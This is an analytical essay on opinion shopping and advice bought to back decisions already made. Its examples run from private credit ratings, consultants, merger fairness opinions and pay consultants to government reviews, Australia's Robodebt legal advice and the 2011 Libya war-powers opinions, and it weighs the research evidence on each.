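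### Buyers who want a high rating too

Discounting protects investors only if they want an accurate rating. A US life insurer that buys a bond must hold capital against it, and a higher rating usually means less capital. The insurer may therefore be as pleased with a generous rating as the issuer is, even if it knows the rating is too high. The insurance regulator then has to do the discounting.

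Insurers have bought more and more bonds with private-letter ratings, which agencies do not publish. These holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5 to 12.2 per cent of insurers' bond holdings, according to a study by Columbia Business School researchers quoted in a rebuttal, *Private Credit* (2026). The researchers found that privately rated bonds suffered more lasting losses in value than publicly rated bonds in the same regulatory category, yet agencies downgraded them less often. They concluded that private ratings systematically understated risk, according to Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). The rating agency KBRA disputes the findings.

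An earlier comparison by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which sets standards for US state regulators, covered 109 securities that its staff had graded and that later received private ratings. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that nearly all the private ratings were higher than the staff's grades, by 2.74 notches on average. The difference was 3.01 notches for smaller agencies and 1.9 for larger ones.

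The Royal Gazette reports that the NAIC retracted the analysis after the industry objected. Even if accurate, the figures cannot show which grade was right. An insurer has little reason to pay for a private rating unless it expects a better one, so the securities that switched would tend to get better grades even if the NAIC's staff had been too harsh. The figures are good evidence that insurers could find a more favourable opinion, but weaker evidence that the opinion was wrong.

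Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Ratings Face Fresh Scrutiny From Global Watchdogs* (2025) reported that the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, was also concerned about rating shopping in private markets. Its officials noted that private credit is not covered by the rules written for securitisation after the financial crisis, which typically require several independent ratings. The CDO evidence gives some reason to doubt that a second rating would be enough if both agencies depend on the same clients.

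The NAIC chose a different remedy in August 2024, when it voted to let its staff challenge ratings they consider unreasonable. Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper* gives January 2026 as the start date of this power, but KBRA (2026) wrote in June that the NAIC had delayed it.

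## Consultants and bankers hired to back a board's decision

A regulator can at least compare an insurer's private rating with its own grade, but company directors can buy advice that nobody outside the company ever reads. They may want help with a choice, or justification for one they have already made.

To tell whether advice informed a board's decision or only justified it, an outsider would need to know when the directors made up their minds and whether contrary advice would have changed them. Outsiders seldom know either, but they know more about some advisers than others. Management consultancies keep their client lists confidential. When a bank vouches for the price of a merger, however, its valuation is disclosed to shareholders, and large US companies must name the consultants who advise on the chief executive's pay. The research on bankers and pay consultants is therefore firmer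 than the research on management consultants.

### What people say about management consultants

Critics have long said that executives hire consultants to recommend what the executives already intend to do. In *What Does Consulting Do?* (2025), Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer surveyed 70 academics, mostly economists and management scholars, and 37 current or former consultants, most of them senior. They asked whether consultants usually help managers carry out tough decisions, such as layoffs, by reducing resistance and lending legitimacy to choices the managers would like to make anyway. Sixty-four per cent of the academics and 52 per cent of the consultants agreed, while about a fifth of each group disagreed.

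It matters that so many consultants agreed, because the statement is unflattering to them. But the researchers recruited them through Princeton's alumni network and personal contacts, and only about a fifth of those invited replied. The statement also combines two ideas, so someone who thinks consultants help overcome resistance to a good plan could agree with it without thinking the advice was a sham.

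The consultants' written comments are similarly ambiguous. One wrote that clients use consultants to "arrive at agreed conclusions faster and sell them more convincingly to stakeholders". Another said that consultants often bring decision-makers ideas that someone in the company already had. A third mentioned problems that are "too political to solve internally". Only the first comes close to describing legitimation, and even those clients may not have decided beforehand.

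Bouwmeester, in *The paradoxical image of consultant expertise*, found that most criticism of consultants comes from employees of the client organisations, not from academics. These employees see the decisions up close, but they are not neutral, because they may lose their jobs as a result.

In *Consultants as legitimizers*, Bouwmeester and van Werven (2011) compared two consulting reports on each of four public-sector decisions, one by a consultant who supported the decision-maker and one by a consultant who acted as devil's advocate. They also interviewed the consultants. Legitimizers are often suspected of being the decision-maker's political allies, and the study looked at how they try to overcome that suspicion. A suspicious audience may give a legitimizer a reason to argue with some care.

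Four cases are too few to show how common legitimation is, and in all of them somebody had commissioned an opposing report. A company's employees or small shareholders usually have neither the money nor the information to do that, so the report supporting a board's decision is often the only one.

### What happened at 296 Belgian companies

Bijnens and colleagues also measured what happens to companies that hire consultants. Belgian businesses must tell the tax authority each year how much they sold to each business customer. The researchers used these records for 2002 to 2023 to find payments to the ten largest specialist strategy consultancies. They left out the Big Four accounting firms, which also sell consulting but earn most of their income from audit and tax work. They also left out financial companies and government bodies.

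The study identified 313 companies by the first year in which their spending on consultants was at least €50,000 and at least three times its average over the previous three years. Of these, 296 had records running from four years before that year to four years after. These companies spent about €600,000 on average in the first year, or 3 per cent of their wage bill. A year later, fewer than 40 per cent were still paying a consultancy.

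The comparison group came from companies that never hired any of the ten consultancies. For each year and broad sector, a statistical procedure weighted these companies so that their average followed the same path as the clients' average before the consultants arrived. Any gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect.

| Outcome, averaged over the year of hiring and the next four | Estimated change |
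|---|---|
| Value added per worker | up 3.6% |
| Revenue per worker | up 5.8% |
| Average wage | up 2.7% |
| Employment | down about 2.5%, not statistically significant |
| Workers' share of value added | no clear change |
| Profit margin | no clear change |
| Dismissals | small rise |
| Number of sites | no clear change |

The estimates are imprecise. The standard error for value added per worker is 1.8 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 7 per cent.

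These results count against the idea that consultants mainly provide cover for cutting jobs and pay. Wages rose, workers kept their share of the income, and companies did not close sites. The academics in the survey had predicted more dismissals than the researchers found. The consultants were too optimistic, predicting a 15 per cent rise in revenue when the estimated rise was about 1 per cent.

The results are much less informative about legitimation. If a board has already settled on a reorganisation and hires consultants to get it past reluctant managers, productivity would rise just as it would if the consultants had thought of the plan. Bijnens and colleagues list legitimation as one of the ways consulting might work, and say it could let managers do things they otherwise could not, or do the same things with less conflict. They also caution that their estimates may partly reflect which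 companies choose to hire consultants, and when.

The gains were larger at companies that had been less productive, which fits the view that consultants bring useful knowledge, since these companies had the most to learn. But they may also have had the most overdue decisions.

A better test would use companies that wanted consultants and could not get them. Half of the surveyed consultants said they had turned clients away because of a conflict of interest, such as existing work for a competitor. If the rejected companies went ahead with the same plans and did equally well, the consultants' advice would have added little, but nobody keeps systematic records of these refusals. Bijnens and colleagues also note that evidence is lacking on who inside a company chooses to hire consultants.

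The popular claim that consultants are usually hired to endorse a decision already made therefore rests more on testimony than on measurement. Many informed people believe it, but the best company-level data neither confirm nor refute it.

### Why boards buy fairness opinions

When one company buys another, each board can ask a financial adviser, typically an investment bank, for a fairness opinion, which is a written judgment on whether the price is fair to that board's shareholders. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a typical opinion gives a range of fair prices, and the actual price should fall within it.

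Boards have routinely bought fairness opinions since *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which shareholders of Trans Union Corp. sued its directors for selling the company for too little. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the directors because they had made too little effort to learn what the company was worth. The law still almost never requires a fairness opinion, but according to *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations* (Shaffer, 2019), directors of companies that receive takeover offers have since treated one as effectively mandatory.

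Kisgen, Qian and Song found in *Are fairness opinions fair?* (2009) that 80 per cent of target companies and 37 per cent of acquirers obtained a fairness opinion between 1994 and 2003. Fairness opinions cost $500,000 to $750,000 on average in the 2000s, according to *How Do Multiple Regulators Regulate* (2024).

Carney, in *Fairness Opinions*, argues that the opinions exist because judges believe an expert can determine a company's value and because the law protects directors who rely on experts. He thinks banks rarely write them for the benefit of ordinary shareholders. On this view, the main audience is a judge who may later examine how the directors behaved. The ruling in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* punished directors for being ill-informed, which gave well-informed directors a reason to pay for proof. Davidoff (2006), in *Fairness Opinions*, urged the Delaware courts to drop the implicit requirement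 to obtain an opinion when the market had set the price.

The bank may want the merger to go ahead as much as the board does, because banks often earn their advisory fees only if it closes. The finance professor Matthew Cain explains this in *Contrary to popular belief, investment banks do add value to M&As* (2012). A bank may also have a stake in the other side. *How Do Multiple Regulators Regulate* gives the example of a bank that judges the price on the target's behalf while owning 3 per cent of the buyer, which would gain from a low price. Banks are supposed to disclose such conflicts, but SEC staff may lack the time to investigate banks that do not.

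### How a valuation can follow the price

A bank that wants to support an agreed price rarely has to say anything false, because valuations depend on assumptions that reasonable people dispute. One common method, discounted cash flow, adds up the cash a company will produce in future and marks down later years at a chosen discount rate. If the cash grows at a steady rate for ever, the sum simplifies to

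value = next year's cash / (discount rate − growth rate)

Suppose a company will produce $50 million in cash next year, and that amount will grow by 2 per cent a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the company is worth $50 million / (0.10 − 0.02), or $625 million. At 9 per cent it is worth $714 million, and at 11 per cent $556 million. A bank that thinks the right rate is between 9 and 11 per cent can call any price from $556 million to $714 million fair.

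Shaffer tested whether banks use this freedom to justify the price. He studied discounted cash flow valuations of listed takeover targets from 2006 to 2016. Nobody can observe a target's true value, but finance theory and industry practice give a fairly clear guide to its discount rate, so he measured how far each bank's rate departed from that guide.

Banks' departures from the guide's discount rate varied with the premium, the amount by which the offer exceeds the target's earlier share price. When the premium was 5 percentage points lower, banks used a discount rate about 0.1 point higher than the guide suggested. In a typical case this cut the valuation by about 1.5 points of premium, about 30 per cent of the 5-point cut a bank would have made if it had simply fitted its valuation to the price.

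A low price could also reflect a risk that the standard guide misses, in which case a higher rate would be right. But the bias shrank in later years, especially among investment banks. Shaffer thinks this was probably because a Delaware court had criticised Goldman Sachs's after-the-fact valuations in the Southern Peru case. If the adjustments had only reflected real risks, a judge's criticism should not have reduced them.

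A second method values the target by comparing it with similar listed companies. If those companies sell for twice their annual sales, the method values the target at twice its own. The bank chooses the comparison companies. Duke University's *Summary of “The Strategic Choice of Peers in M&A Valuations”* (2021) describes how Claudia Imperatore and three colleagues tested whether legal risk influences that choice.

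Shareholders who think a merger price is too low can ask a judge to set a fair value for their shares. A Delaware ruling in 2007 made such lawsuits much more attractive, and hedge funds began to specialise in them. Imperatore and colleagues examined 663 valuations commissioned by target companies between 2000 and 2015, comparing targets incorporated in Delaware with those incorporated elsewhere, before and after the ruling.

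Banks for Delaware targets responded by choosing comparison companies with valuations about 33 per cent lower, relative to the other targets, which made the agreed price look generous. The shift appeared in large deals but not small ones. It was stronger when the target's chief executive was going to keep a job in the merged company and owned little of the target's stock, and so had more to lose from a lawsuit than from a low price.

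A ruling that strengthened shareholders' rights had given boards another reason to pay for advice that supported their decisions. Using lower-valued comparison companies seems to have helped protect boards from lawsuits. Lawsuits became more likely for Delaware targets in general, but the increase was 20.3 per cent for those with highly valued comparison companies and only 6.4 per cent for those with lower-valued ones. Premiums also rose less at the second group, so their shareholders may have received less money.

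### What fairness opinions still tell investors

Valuations that favour the client can still contain information. Cain and Denis analysed mergers between 1998 and 2005 in *Do Fairness Opinion Valuations Contain Useful Information?* (2010), and published the work in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2013. Acquirers' banks were more optimistic about the target than the target's own banks, which helped to justify the purchase. But when a bank valued the target further above the offer price, share prices reacted more favourably, both when the companies announced the merger and when the opinion became public, so investors had evidently learned something from the valuation.

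Cain compares the opinions to stock analysts' recommendations, which tend to be a little too favourable. An investor can discount every recommendation slightly and still learn from the differences between them. Suppose every acquirer's bank adds 10 per cent to its honest valuation. A target valued at 30 per cent above the offer is still a better buy than one valued at 12 per cent above. Discounting fails if some banks add 10 per cent and others add 30, and investors cannot tell which banks add more.

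The evidence of bias is weaker on the selling side. Cain said in 2012 that target-side valuations were too low by some measures, which would make it easier for directors to accept an offer. His doctoral thesis, *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, found them correct on average.

Shaffer checked valuations against later events by studying the few mergers that collapsed, usually because regulators objected, after the companies had disclosed the valuation. The targets remained independent, and those with higher valuations had better share returns in the following years than those with lower ones, even after he allowed for the premium they had lost. This may be because the banks had seen confidential information, or because careful valuation works.

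Fees that depend on a deal closing matter less than critics suppose. Cain and Denis found that valuations were no less accurate when the fee was contingent. In a thesis, Cain found that acquirers' banks were no more biased when they had worked for either company before. Calomiris and Hitscherich (2005) studied cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash directly for their shares. If contingent fees tempted the target's bank to accept a low price, premiums should have been higher when the bank's fee was fixed, but they were not.

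These comparisons would miss any bias that affects all banks alike. A bank on a fixed fee wants to be hired for the client's next merger, or by other clients, so it also has a reason to please the board. Still, the evidence suggests that requiring fixed fees would do little to reduce bias.

Investors discount fairness opinions to some extent. Kisgen and colleagues found that an acquirer's shares did 2.3 per cent worse around the announcement if the acquirer had bought an opinion, especially if it was paying a high premium. They interpret this as investors' scepticism about the deals. But acquirers with an opinion also paid lower premiums, and lower still if several advisers gave opinions. Opinions bought by targets made no difference to the outcome, which is consistent with boards buying them for legal protection.

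An acquirer's board may be more likely to buy a fairness opinion when it expects criticism, in which case the poor share returns would come from the deal rather than the opinion. Using a sample from 1996 to 2011, Liu (2015) found in *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions* that fairness opinions did not harm shareholders once companies' reasons for seeking them were taken into account.

### Pay consultants and the choice of peers

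About 90 per cent of large US companies hire consultants to advise on executive pay, according to *Compensation Consultants* (Chacon, Gordon and Yore, 2025). The consultants supply data on what other companies pay, choose peer companies for comparison and recommend a package. Their advice may also protect directors if somebody challenges the package in court.

The choice of peers can change the median a good deal. Suppose five peers pay their chief executives $6 million, $8 million, $10 million, $12 million and $14 million. The median is $10 million. If the consultant replaces the two lowest with companies that pay $13 million and $15 million, the median rises to $13 million, even though every pay figure is still accurate.

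A pay consultant has two possible motives for backing a board's decision. One is repeat business. Warren Buffett asked in 2017 what consultant would ever get another assignment after recommending pay in the bottom quarter. He blamed the situation and did not think the people were evil. The other motive is selling the same company other services. A consultant that also runs its benefits scheme, for example, risks losing that larger contract by annoying the chief executive.

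A 2007 report by a US House committee, *Conflicts of Interest Among Executive Compensation Consultants*, found that the median chief executive's salary was 67 per cent higher at the Fortune 250 companies whose consultants had the largest conflicts. In 30 instances, companies had told shareholders that a consultant was independent while paying it for other services. But the biggest companies tend to pay more and to buy more services, so the 67 per cent difference does not measure the conflicts' effect on pay.

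More careful studies disagree. In *Executive pay and "independent" compensation consultants*, Murphy and Sandino (2010) found higher pay in the US and Canada where the consultant sold other services. They had also expected higher pay where the consultant worked for management, but in the US they found that pay was higher where the consultant worked for the board.

*Corporate Governance, Compensation Consultants, and CEO Pay Levels*, by Armstrong, Ittner and Larcker, covered 2,110 companies and found no sign that conflicted consultants led to higher pay. Companies with weak governance paid their chief executives more and were more likely to use consultants. Among companies with similar governance, those with consultants did not pay significantly more than those without.

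That result indicates that consultants do not push up pay, but boards may still use them to justify pay they had already chosen. If a weak board pays generously with or without a consultant, the consultant's report has not changed the amount, as one would expect if the report was meant to justify it.

A later study, Murphy and Sandino's *Compensation Consultants and the Level, Composition, and Complexity of CEO Pay* (2020), did find that companies with consultants paid their CEOs more, even after matching companies on economic and governance measures. Conflicts of interest explained part of the difference, but most of it came from the consultants' effect on pay plans, which differed in composition and were more complex.

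### A disclosure rule that changed who looked independent

In 2009 the SEC announced a rule requiring companies to disclose the fees they paid a pay consultant if they also bought more than $120,000 of other services from it. A company whose consultant advised only on pay did not have to disclose the fees. The rule took effect in February 2010.

*New Evidence on Compensation Consultants and CEO Pay*, by Chu, Faasse and Rau, describes how the consultancies reacted quickly. Hewitt, Mercer and Towers Watson, which sold many services, spun off businesses that advised only on executive pay and were run by former senior partners. The market share of such specialists rose from 47 per cent to 62 per cent in 2010 and 79 per cent in 2012.

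In the researchers' 2014 draft, companies that switched to specialist consultants paid their chief executives 9.7 per cent more at the median than similar companies that stayed with a multi-service consultant. If cross-selling had been inflating pay, the companies that switched should have started paying less.

The published version, *Do compensation consultants enable higher CEO pay?* (2018), explains this by how companies sorted themselves under the rule. Companies that had probably used consultants to set pay sensibly could keep them and publish the fees. Those that had probably used consultants to enrich the chief executive at shareholders' expense had more to gain from an adviser who looked independent, which the new specialists offered. The researchers conclude that not all multi-service consultants are conflicted and not all specialists protect shareholders.

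This selection may also explain why Murphy and Sandino found higher pay where the consultant worked for the board. A board that already plans to pay generously has good reason to choose the adviser shareholders are least likely to doubt. The evidence is indirect, though, because researchers infer a company's motive from its choice of consultant.

Managers also got round the board's consultant by hiring their own to work alongside it. According to the 2014 draft, they became more likely to do this after the rule. Median pay was 12.9 per cent lower at companies where only the board had a consultant than at similar companies where managers had one too.

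### Boards that dismiss generous consultants

If consultants keep their jobs by pleasing chief executives, a consultant who recommends too little pay should lose the work. The 2014 draft found some support for this, because consultants were less likely to be replaced after the chief executive's pay rose.

Chacon and colleagues studied 6,230 annual observations of large and medium-sized US companies from 2007 to 2014, and estimated how far each chief executive's pay was from the level expected for that company. More than a fifth of companies changed pay consultants each year. They were more likely to do so after pay had been far from the expected level, especially if it had been too high.

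Pay then fell by an average of $213,700 at companies that had overpaid their chief executive, and did not change noticeably elsewhere. The new consultants were less likely to add highly paid peers to the comparison group. Shareholders gave directors more votes after a change of consultant.

Both findings can be true. A pay rise may bring the chief executive up to the normal level, and a consultant who recommends it has done nothing that a board would punish. Chacon and colleagues measured overpayment, which is what shareholders complain about. The board had hired the consultant at nearly 90 per cent of the companies they studied, so the chief executive who benefited from generous advice was usually not formally the client. Generous consultants were less likely to lose their jobs where the chief executive was powerful or the board weak.

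Goh and Gupta (2010) looked most directly for opinion shopping, in a study of changes of pay consultant at FTSE 350 companies in the UK from 2002 to 2008. Total pay did not rise after a change, but salaries did, and the package became less risky for the executive. They treated this as limited evidence of opinion shopping. Chacon and colleagues object that the study combined overpaid and underpaid executives, whose boards would have had opposite reasons for a change.

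### The case for advice after the choice

An endorsement can be useful even after a board has made its choice. The consultants in Bijnens and colleagues' survey described companies where people could not agree, or where a sound idea had never reached anyone with the power to act on it. An outsider who is not involved in the company's disputes can end an argument that would otherwise continue. Bijnens and colleagues compare the consultants' role to that of formal worker representation, which also carries information upwards and makes decisions easier to accept.

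Spreading responsibility has a similar defence. Directors who had to answer personally for every valuation might refuse good mergers, and few could do the valuation themselves. The danger is that nobody ends up responsible, because directors can say they relied on the bank, and Carney argues that courts should hold the bank liable only for fraud.

The adviser may also find a mistake, but that only helps if the board is still willing to stop. That willingness is hard to see from outside because the published opinions all come from mergers that companies went on to announce. A bank leaves no opinion for researchers to study if it privately persuades directors to abandon a bad merger, or if it refuses to call the price fair and loses the work to another bank.

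## Government reviews and legal advice commissioned for a settled policy

Government departments buy advice too, sometimes from the same consultancies as companies. Parliament, the courts and voters judge the resulting policies, often without seeing all the advice behind them. Shareholders can read a bank's fairness opinion, but governments usually keep legal advice confidential.

### Policy-based evidence making

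From the late 1990s, British ministers promised "evidence-based policy", meaning they would find out what worked before deciding what to do. Critics reversed the phrase, as in the title of the epidemiologist Michael Marmot's 2004 editorial in the medical journal *BMJ*, "Evidence based policy or policy based evidence?" The phrase "policy-based evidence making", whose origin is unclear, came to mean commissioning or selecting research to support a policy ministers have already adopted.

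The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, said in its 2006 report *Scientific Advice, Risk and Evidence Based Policy Making* that ministers should not pick out evidence to support a policy they had already agreed on, or commission research to justify one. Willis (2006), the committee's chair, explained that the MPs had tested the government's commitment to evidence with three case studies, on exposure to electromagnetic fields, the classification of illegal drugs, and identity cards. The committee also heard from the criminologist Tim Hope about the Home Office's handling of research, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Critical thinking about the uses of research*.

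The MPs objected to ministers who presented policies adopted for political reasons as if they rested on research, but did not ask ministers to follow the evidence in every case. Willis accepted that governments may adopt policies for political reasons, according to *Scientific Advice, Risk and Evidence Based Policy Making* (2006), the Foundation for Science and Technology's summary of a meeting where he spoke. *Govt should not 'disguise' policies with science*, a news report, lists identity cards and the Sure Start children's centres among the flagship programmes whose evidence the committee questioned.

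In a 2008 article on European Union immigration policy, the political scientist Christina Boswell distinguished three functions of expert knowledge. The instrumental function is to help officials solve a problem. The legitimising function is to lend an organisation authority by making it look competent to run its field. The substantiating function is to support a particular position in a dispute. A transport ministry might commission a traffic study to decide where to build a road, to show that it takes expert advice, or to defeat opponents of a route it has already announced. In the last case, as in the political model that Carol Weiss described, the ministry has a motive to shop for an opinion.

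### Where a department can steer a review

A government that appoints a sympathetic chair may not need to interfere further in a review. In 2014 Tony Abbott's Australian government, which blamed the country's renewable energy target for raising electricity prices, chose the businessman Dick Warburton to lead a review of the target. Warburton had publicly doubted that human emissions were the main cause of global warming. His panel recommended scaling the target back, although its own modelling suggested that the target would have little long-term effect on household bills. The panel argued that the target was an expensive way to cut emissions. A chair with other views might have agreed, but the government had still selected one whose doubts about the cause of global warming were already public.

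The terms of reference determine which questions a review can answer. *Evaluation under contract* (LSE GV314 Group, 2014) collects examples from academics who evaluated British government policies. One said the department told the researchers at the start that the purpose was to show a programme was cost-effective. Another, who was running an experiment, could not compare the policy with a realistic control group and thought the answer "was not worth having".

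A short timetable or a small budget can rule out the methods most likely to reveal a failure. Chris Salisbury and colleagues studied evaluations of an English health policy and found that the time, money and methods specified by the department could prevent clear judgments. Evaluators relied on comments from service providers and measures of satisfaction, which tend to make a policy look better than a controlled trial does.

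Ministers can also make a decision before the evidence arrives, and then control when the public sees that evidence. In June 2013 the British government announced that it would extend its Troubled Families programme, which paid councils to help families with problems such as truancy and crime, to 400,000 more families. The national evaluation was still years from completion. It found no consistent evidence that the programme had a significant effect. The government published it in October 2016, two months after the BBC had reported its findings. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee later called the responsible department evasive about the reasons for the delay in publication.

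Officials can also try to influence a report when they comment on drafts. One of the GV314 Group's respondents described an official who demanded a set of figures, against the researchers' advice, because he expected them to make the programme look better. When the figures did not, he wanted them removed. The project team emailed or telephoned four or five times a day until the researchers took them out of the executive summary.

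Finally, a department can leave a report unpublished or make it hard to find. A Labour government had commissioned a study from another respondent, who completed it for the coalition government that took office in 2010. The department "buried" the study among historical research on its website. A change of government can thus make a favourable report unwelcome.

### How often researchers met pressure, and how far they yielded

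The GV314 Group was made up of staff and students at the London School of Economics and named after an undergraduate course. In autumn 2011 it collected the 215 reports on government-commissioned research since 2005 that it could find online. It wrote to the academics among their authors, and to others whose university websites mentioned such work. Of the 357 people it contacted, 204 (57 per cent) replied. The survey covers only academics because researchers at commercial firms had not answered the group's early approaches.

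At the commissioning stage, 49 per cent of respondents disagreed that government was often prepared to risk research that might expose a policy's shortcomings, and 31 per cent agreed. Forty-five per cent said the department already had a clear idea of the precise questions, and another 26 per cent had developed the questions jointly with officials.

Fewer people complained about officials' supervision during the work. Seventeen per cent thought there was too much contact, and 73 per cent thought the amount was about right. Those who thought there was too much were not significantly more or less likely to write a report that supported the policy.

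Researchers came under pressure again when they submitted their drafts. Just over half said that the department had asked for substantial changes, meaning changes that affected the interpretation of the findings or the weight given to them. Of these 89 researchers, 20 per cent made the changes, 74 per cent compromised and 5 per cent refused. In their comments, many said that they had changed the wording but not the substance.

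| What happened | Number of reports | Share supporting the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers set the questions | 43 | 23% |
| Department set the questions | 80 | 50% |
| Both set the questions together | 44 | 57% |
| Department did not ask for changes to the draft | 80 | 46% |
| Researchers compromised on changes | 58 | 52% |
| Researchers made all the changes | 13 | 15% |
| Researchers refused changes | 4 | 50% |

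The link between the questions and the conclusions is the strongest result in the survey, and a link that strong would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The group concludes that departments influence research mainly by specifying it at the start. But departments may leave the questions open when a policy is already in trouble, and a narrow question often has an honest favourable answer. Reports were also most likely to be supportive when the researchers had helped to write the questions, which is hard to explain if departments were simply dictating to them.

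The group found no sign that requests for changes made reports more favourable. This is weak evidence that researchers resisted the requests, because officials have most reason to ask for changes when a draft is critical. If researchers softened a harsh draft into a mildly critical report, the report would still count as unsupportive. Detecting this would require comparing final reports with first drafts, which the survey did not collect.

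The group acknowledges that academics also have an interest in appearing independent. Its respondents may have remembered their compromises as smaller than they were. Even so, their accounts suggest that it matters which officials deal with the researchers. Several described the officials who managed research as allies who protected its integrity from colleagues in charge of policy. Only 4 per cent thought that ministers were prepared to act on social research that contradicted their views.

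### Robodebt's unwelcome legal advice

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme that demanded repayments from people who had received welfare benefits. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. It divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

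Someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and properly claim benefits for the other half. The scheme would spread the $26,000 over the whole year and count $1,000 as hidden earnings in every fortnight on benefits. People who could not disprove these earnings received a debt. The scheme recovered more than A$750 million from more than 380,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

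The Department of Social Services, a separate department responsible for the law on benefits, received advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, a legal magazine. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, let the departments develop the proposal on the basis of a document that warned it would need new legislation. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no change in the law was necessary.

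The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains how the legal objection disappeared. Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services official, told Social Services officials that a revised proposal did not involve averaging, and directed a colleague to make cosmetic changes to the wording. The proposal still used averaging, but because its description had changed, nobody needed to seek a more favourable legal opinion. Withnell said he had believed the revised proposal would use averaging only as a last resort, but the commission rejected this account and found that he had intentionally misled Social Services.

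In January 2017, after heavy public criticism of the scheme, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government administration, began an inquiry. Social Services then obtained new, more favourable legal advice. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of Australian public inquiry, later found that this advice was wrong and that pressure on its author had influenced it.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, left the 2014 advice out of the department's response to the Ombudsman's first request. The department later sent both advices and said the 2014 one had concerned a different proposal. The Royal Commission found this claim false. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and it resumed.

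The anti-corruption investigators found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to them, including Morrison. They did not refer either official for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence.

Human Services avoided some unwelcome advice by not asking for it. In January 2017 its lawyers drafted instructions for the Australian Government Solicitor, which provides legal services to the government. Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary responsible for the scheme, wrote that she was unsure whether she wanted to "scare the horses" by seeking external advice. The chief counsel recommended a legal review of the whole process if the department wanted assurance, but Golightly in effect declined.

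In 2018, Social Services asked an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, for legal advice. InQld's *If legal advice isn’t what the government wants to hear* (2022) reports evidence that the firm's draft was potentially "catastrophic" for the scheme and that nobody took steps to finalise it. According to Lawyers Weekly, the department's secretary said she did not learn of the draft until November 2019. By then the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, had advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The government cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid the money.

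### A report that the department paid for and never received

Human Services had also hired the consultancy PwC in February 2017 to improve the scheme. In *PwC's $1m review failed to question robodebt legality*, Bannister reported from a Senate committee hearing that PwC's task was to map the process and recommend changes, and that it raised no concerns about whether the scheme was lawful.

Golightly supervised the work closely. In April she sent PwC comments on almost every slide of a presentation for the minister's office. At 10.30 one evening she asked PwC to state clearly, if this was its view, that handling most cases online was still the right approach. PwC agreed 13 minutes later. She said that PwC's team had already told her this, so PwC may have believed it. But within two weeks a PwC partner, Shane West, asked a colleague how far they were "selling the message of Malisa" instead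 of presenting their own analysis.

PwC had a 106-page draft by 30 May but never delivered a final version. In June it still invoiced the department for the second half of its fee. The department paid about A$939,000 in all, and neither side has a written record of why PwC withheld the report. According to the minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions without notice on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*, the Royal Commission considered the draft very damning despite its neutral language and noted an error rate of at least 27 per cent. During the hearings, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, suggested that the department had given PwC a "nod and a wink" to bury the report.

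The two inquiries disagree about who stopped the report. The Royal Commission inferred that Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary, had done so to protect the department's reputation and her own. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it more likely that Golightly had stopped it without Campbell's involvement, citing Golightly's attempts to shape the results, her fear of criticism and her authority over the contract, as well as Campbell's sworn denials. Someone gave the instruction, but it is less certain who, because Golightly had died and could not give her own account.

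The inquiries also differ on how much the report would have added. Jason McNamara, the official who dealt with PwC from day to day, testified that the slides were as critical as the draft. The anti-corruption investigators accepted this and concluded that the department was not hiding the failings from the minister. The slides were part of a confidential cabinet submission, whereas officials feared that a separate report would leak or be released under freedom of information law. If this account is right, the client had received the criticism, and the department suppressed the report to keep it from the public.

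The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed rules against leaving legal advice in draft. Within three months of receiving a draft, a department should either have it finalised or record why it decided not to. Budget proposals should include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and state whether the Australian Government Solicitor has agreed with that advice. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, in full or in principle.

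These rules make it harder to quietly ignore advice, but they apply only once a department has asked for it. They also mainly inform ministers and officials. The commission's remaining proposal, which was not among the 56, would have helped the public more by repealing the rule that exempts cabinet documents from freedom of information requests.

### The president's choice of lawyers over Libya

Officials hid a legal disagreement in the Robodebt case, but when US president Barack Obama chose between his lawyers over Libya in 2011, newspapers reported their disagreement within weeks. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 bars US forces from remaining in "hostilities" for more than 60 days without authorisation from Congress. American forces had joined the air campaign against Muammar Gaddafi's government in March, and Congress had not authorised it by the 60-day limit on 20 May.

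The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel normally settles legal questions for the executive branch. Morrison (2011) writes in *Libya, “Hostilities,” the Office of Legal Counsel* that the office customarily asks the affected departments for their views, then gives its best reading of the law, not merely an arguable one. The rest of the executive branch treats the answer as binding unless the attorney general or the president overrules it, which almost never happens.

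According to press reports that Morrison quotes, the White House this time told departmental lawyers to send their views straight to its own counsel, Robert Bauer, who passed them to the president. Caroline Krass, the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, thought the campaign amounted to hostilities. The attorney general, Eric Holder, backed Krass. Bauer and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, disagreed, and Obama adopted their view.

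The administration argued that NATO had taken command in early April and that American forces were no longer in sustained fighting or exchanging fire with the enemy. Since then, however, American aircraft had struck Libyan air defences about 60 times, and drones had fired missiles about 30 times. In *Libya and War Powers*, Koh (2011) defended the president's position before a Senate committee as limited to the facts of that operation.

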